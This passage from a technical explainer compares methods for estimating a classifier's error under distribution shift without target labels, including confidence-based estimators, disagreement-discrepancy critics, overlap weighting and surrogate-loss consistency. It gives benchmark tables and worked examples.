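They compared it with four other estimators that need no target labels. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean probability the model assigns to its predictions. Difference of confidences starts with the source error and adds the fall in mean confidence from source to target. Thresholded confidence sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of source images above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target images above it as the estimated target accuracy. Confidence optimal transport measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on the target are from the source labels.

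In the table, "distance" is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true error. "Covered" is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the prediction. The last two columns are for networks with domain-adversarial training.

| Method | Distance | Covered | Distance (adversarial) | Covered (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.11 | 12% | 0.11 | 2% |
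| Difference of confidences | 0.10 | 17% | 0.11 | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.07 | 30% | 0.08 | 18% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.07 | 26% | 0.08 | 18% |
| Critic on features | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 0.15 | 99% | 0.09 | 75% |
| Critic on logits, no sample term | 0.08 | 76% | 0.06 | 42% |

An estimator that was too high as often as it was too low would cover about half of the cases. The four earlier methods cover 12% to 30%, so they usually underestimate the model's error. The critic on logits covers 99%, as expected from the choice of δ, but its bound is about 15 points above the true error on average. Dropping the sample term nearly halves that gap.

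A simpler way to make an estimator safer is to add a fixed margin to its predicted error. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, setting the margin on all but one benchmark and testing it on the one left out. For a desired coverage of 95%, thresholded confidence covered 94% of cases at an average distance of 0.15, the same distance as the critic on logits. So for most shifts a margin does almost as well as a critic. But when thresholded confidence failed, it overstated accuracy by about 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic.

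How well the earlier estimators work depends heavily on the kind of shift. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ten of them on 29 data sets and 1,444 trained models and measured how well each ranked the models by accuracy. Thresholded confidence had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.95 on artificially corrupted photographs, but only 0.05 on a set of chest X-rays where the target was women who were ill. On the X-rays, difference of confidences and confidence optimal transport ranked the models in nearly reverse order, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.79. The benchmark excluded methods that train an additional model, so it doesn't show how well critics would do.

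### Checking the assumption with labels

Because the assumption is equivalent to the bound, target labels can confirm it afterwards. If the assumption were false, the measured target error would almost certainly exceed the source error plus the discrepancy minus a sampling margin of

√( 2 · (n_S + n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (n_S · n_T) )

A measured error below that level therefore shows that the assumption holds, except with probability δ. With 10,000 examples from each domain and a δ of one in a million, the margin is 0.07.

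Rosenfeld and Garg ran this test on the shifts with at least 500 target images, leaving out domain-adversarial networks. It confirmed the assumption for 56% of shifts with features and 26% with logits. The test is inconclusive for the other shifts, because a tight bound is too close to the true error to pass even when the assumption holds.

A hospital without labels can't run the test on its own images, but a developer with several sources can run it on each held-out source and at least check whether the assumption holds for shifts of that kind.

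### When training hides the shift

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that the bound would be less reliable for networks with domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart. Any critic can be turned into a domain classifier that labels an input "target" wherever the critic disagrees with the model. Its accuracy on equal-sized source and target batches is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the critic's discrepancy, so a critic with a discrepancy of 0.4 would identify the domain 70% of the time. If no classifier can identify the domain from the trained features more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.1. This limit would not be guaranteed if only linear domain classifiers were held to 55%, because the domain classifier built from a linear critic is usually not linear.

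Training doesn't limit the discrepancy with the correct labels in this way, because the labels depend on the image and not on the network's features. In the shifted-interval example, the extractor that drops the whole-number part of each input gives every critic a discrepancy of 0, so the bound is 0.05, below the true target error of 0.25.

Coverage for these networks fell to 75% with logits. It stayed at 100% with the full features, perhaps because adversarial training had not removed every difference that a new critic could detect. In the failed cases, the logit version overstated accuracy by 5 points on average, compared with 10 to 11 points for the earlier estimators.

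### Discounting the overlap

The critic's two goals conflict wherever the domains overlap. If an image is equally common in both, agreeing and disagreeing on it give the same discrepancy, so training favors neither. *ODD* argues that this makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree more than necessary.

Its remedy is to train a domain classifier first, then multiply the disagreement loss on each target image by the estimated probability that the image came from the target domain. An image equally likely to be from either domain gets a weight of one half, and one clearly from the target gets a weight near one. Source images keep their full weight, so the critic tends to agree with the model where the domains overlap.

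This requires another assumption, that the model's errors in the overlap are no more common on the target than on the source. With two classes and an accurate domain classifier, the weighted critic disagrees with the model only where the target is more than about 1.6 times as dense as the source, while the unweighted critic disagrees wherever the target is denser. Suppose the model misclassifies every image of one kind and no others, and that kind makes up 10% of the source and 15% of the target, a ratio of 1.5. The model's error rises from 0.10 on the source to 0.15 on the target, but the weighted critic agrees with the model on those images. If the target is no denser than the source anywhere else, the bound without its sample term stays at 0.10, below the target error.

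The paper reran the earlier experiments on nearly the same benchmarks, plus a set of online comments.

| Networks and critic | Distance, plain | Distance, weighted | Covered, plain | Covered, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, features | 0.284 | 0.254 | 100% | 99% |
| Ordinary, logits | 0.153 | 0.119 | 99% | 93% |
| Domain-adversarial, logits | 0.088 | 0.074 | 75% | 73% |

For ordinary networks with logits, the weighted bound is about 3 points closer to the true error than the unweighted one, but it holds in 93% of cases when δ is set for 99%. Where only the weighted bound failed, it was off by only 2.5 points on average. *ODD* suggests that the failures may come from overestimating the overlap, which would make the critic agree with the model too often.

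### Losses that miss the largest disagreement

Gradient descent can't maximise the discrepancy directly because a count of disagreements changes in jumps, so every method trains the critic on a smoother surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if minimising it also maximises the true discrepancy, given unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, published in December 2025, proves that Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate is not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes.

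An example with ten classes shows why. Suppose one kind of image makes up 40% of the source and 60% of the target. The best critic disagrees with the model on these images only, for a discrepancy of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If training starts from a critic that gives all ten classes equal scores, the source loss pulls the score of the model's label up relative to the others with a strength of 0.9, and the target loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.5. Weighted by how common the images are, the pull is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the push is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The critic therefore learns to agree with the model, and its discrepancy is 0.

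With ten classes, this happens wherever the target is between 1 and 1.8 times as dense as the source. If the model is wrong on exactly these images, its error rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but the bound stays at 0.4 however much data there is.

The paper proposes a different loss for target images, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's label. It states that this surrogate is consistent for any number of classes, but the example contradicts this. The combined loss is lowest when p is 0.4 on the images in question, however the critic divides the remaining 0.6 among the other classes. If one class gets all of it, the critic disagrees with the model, as it should. But if the nine other classes share it equally, each gets 0.067, so the critic still predicts the model's label and the discrepancy is 0. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below one half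 would fix this.

The new loss nevertheless works better in practice. It found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. In another test, on 8 of the benchmarks, the researchers slightly altered some target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in every case when half were.

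Its bounds also failed less often than Rosenfeld and Garg's, but for small δ both failed at rates above δ. Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates at or below δ, but their figures exclude domain-adversarial networks, which the newer experiments include.

Critics can also detect harmful shifts without producing a bound. A test by Ginsberg and colleagues flags a shift as harmful when a critic disagrees with the model unusually often on new data. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity, the new loss raised the test's AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 target patients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20.
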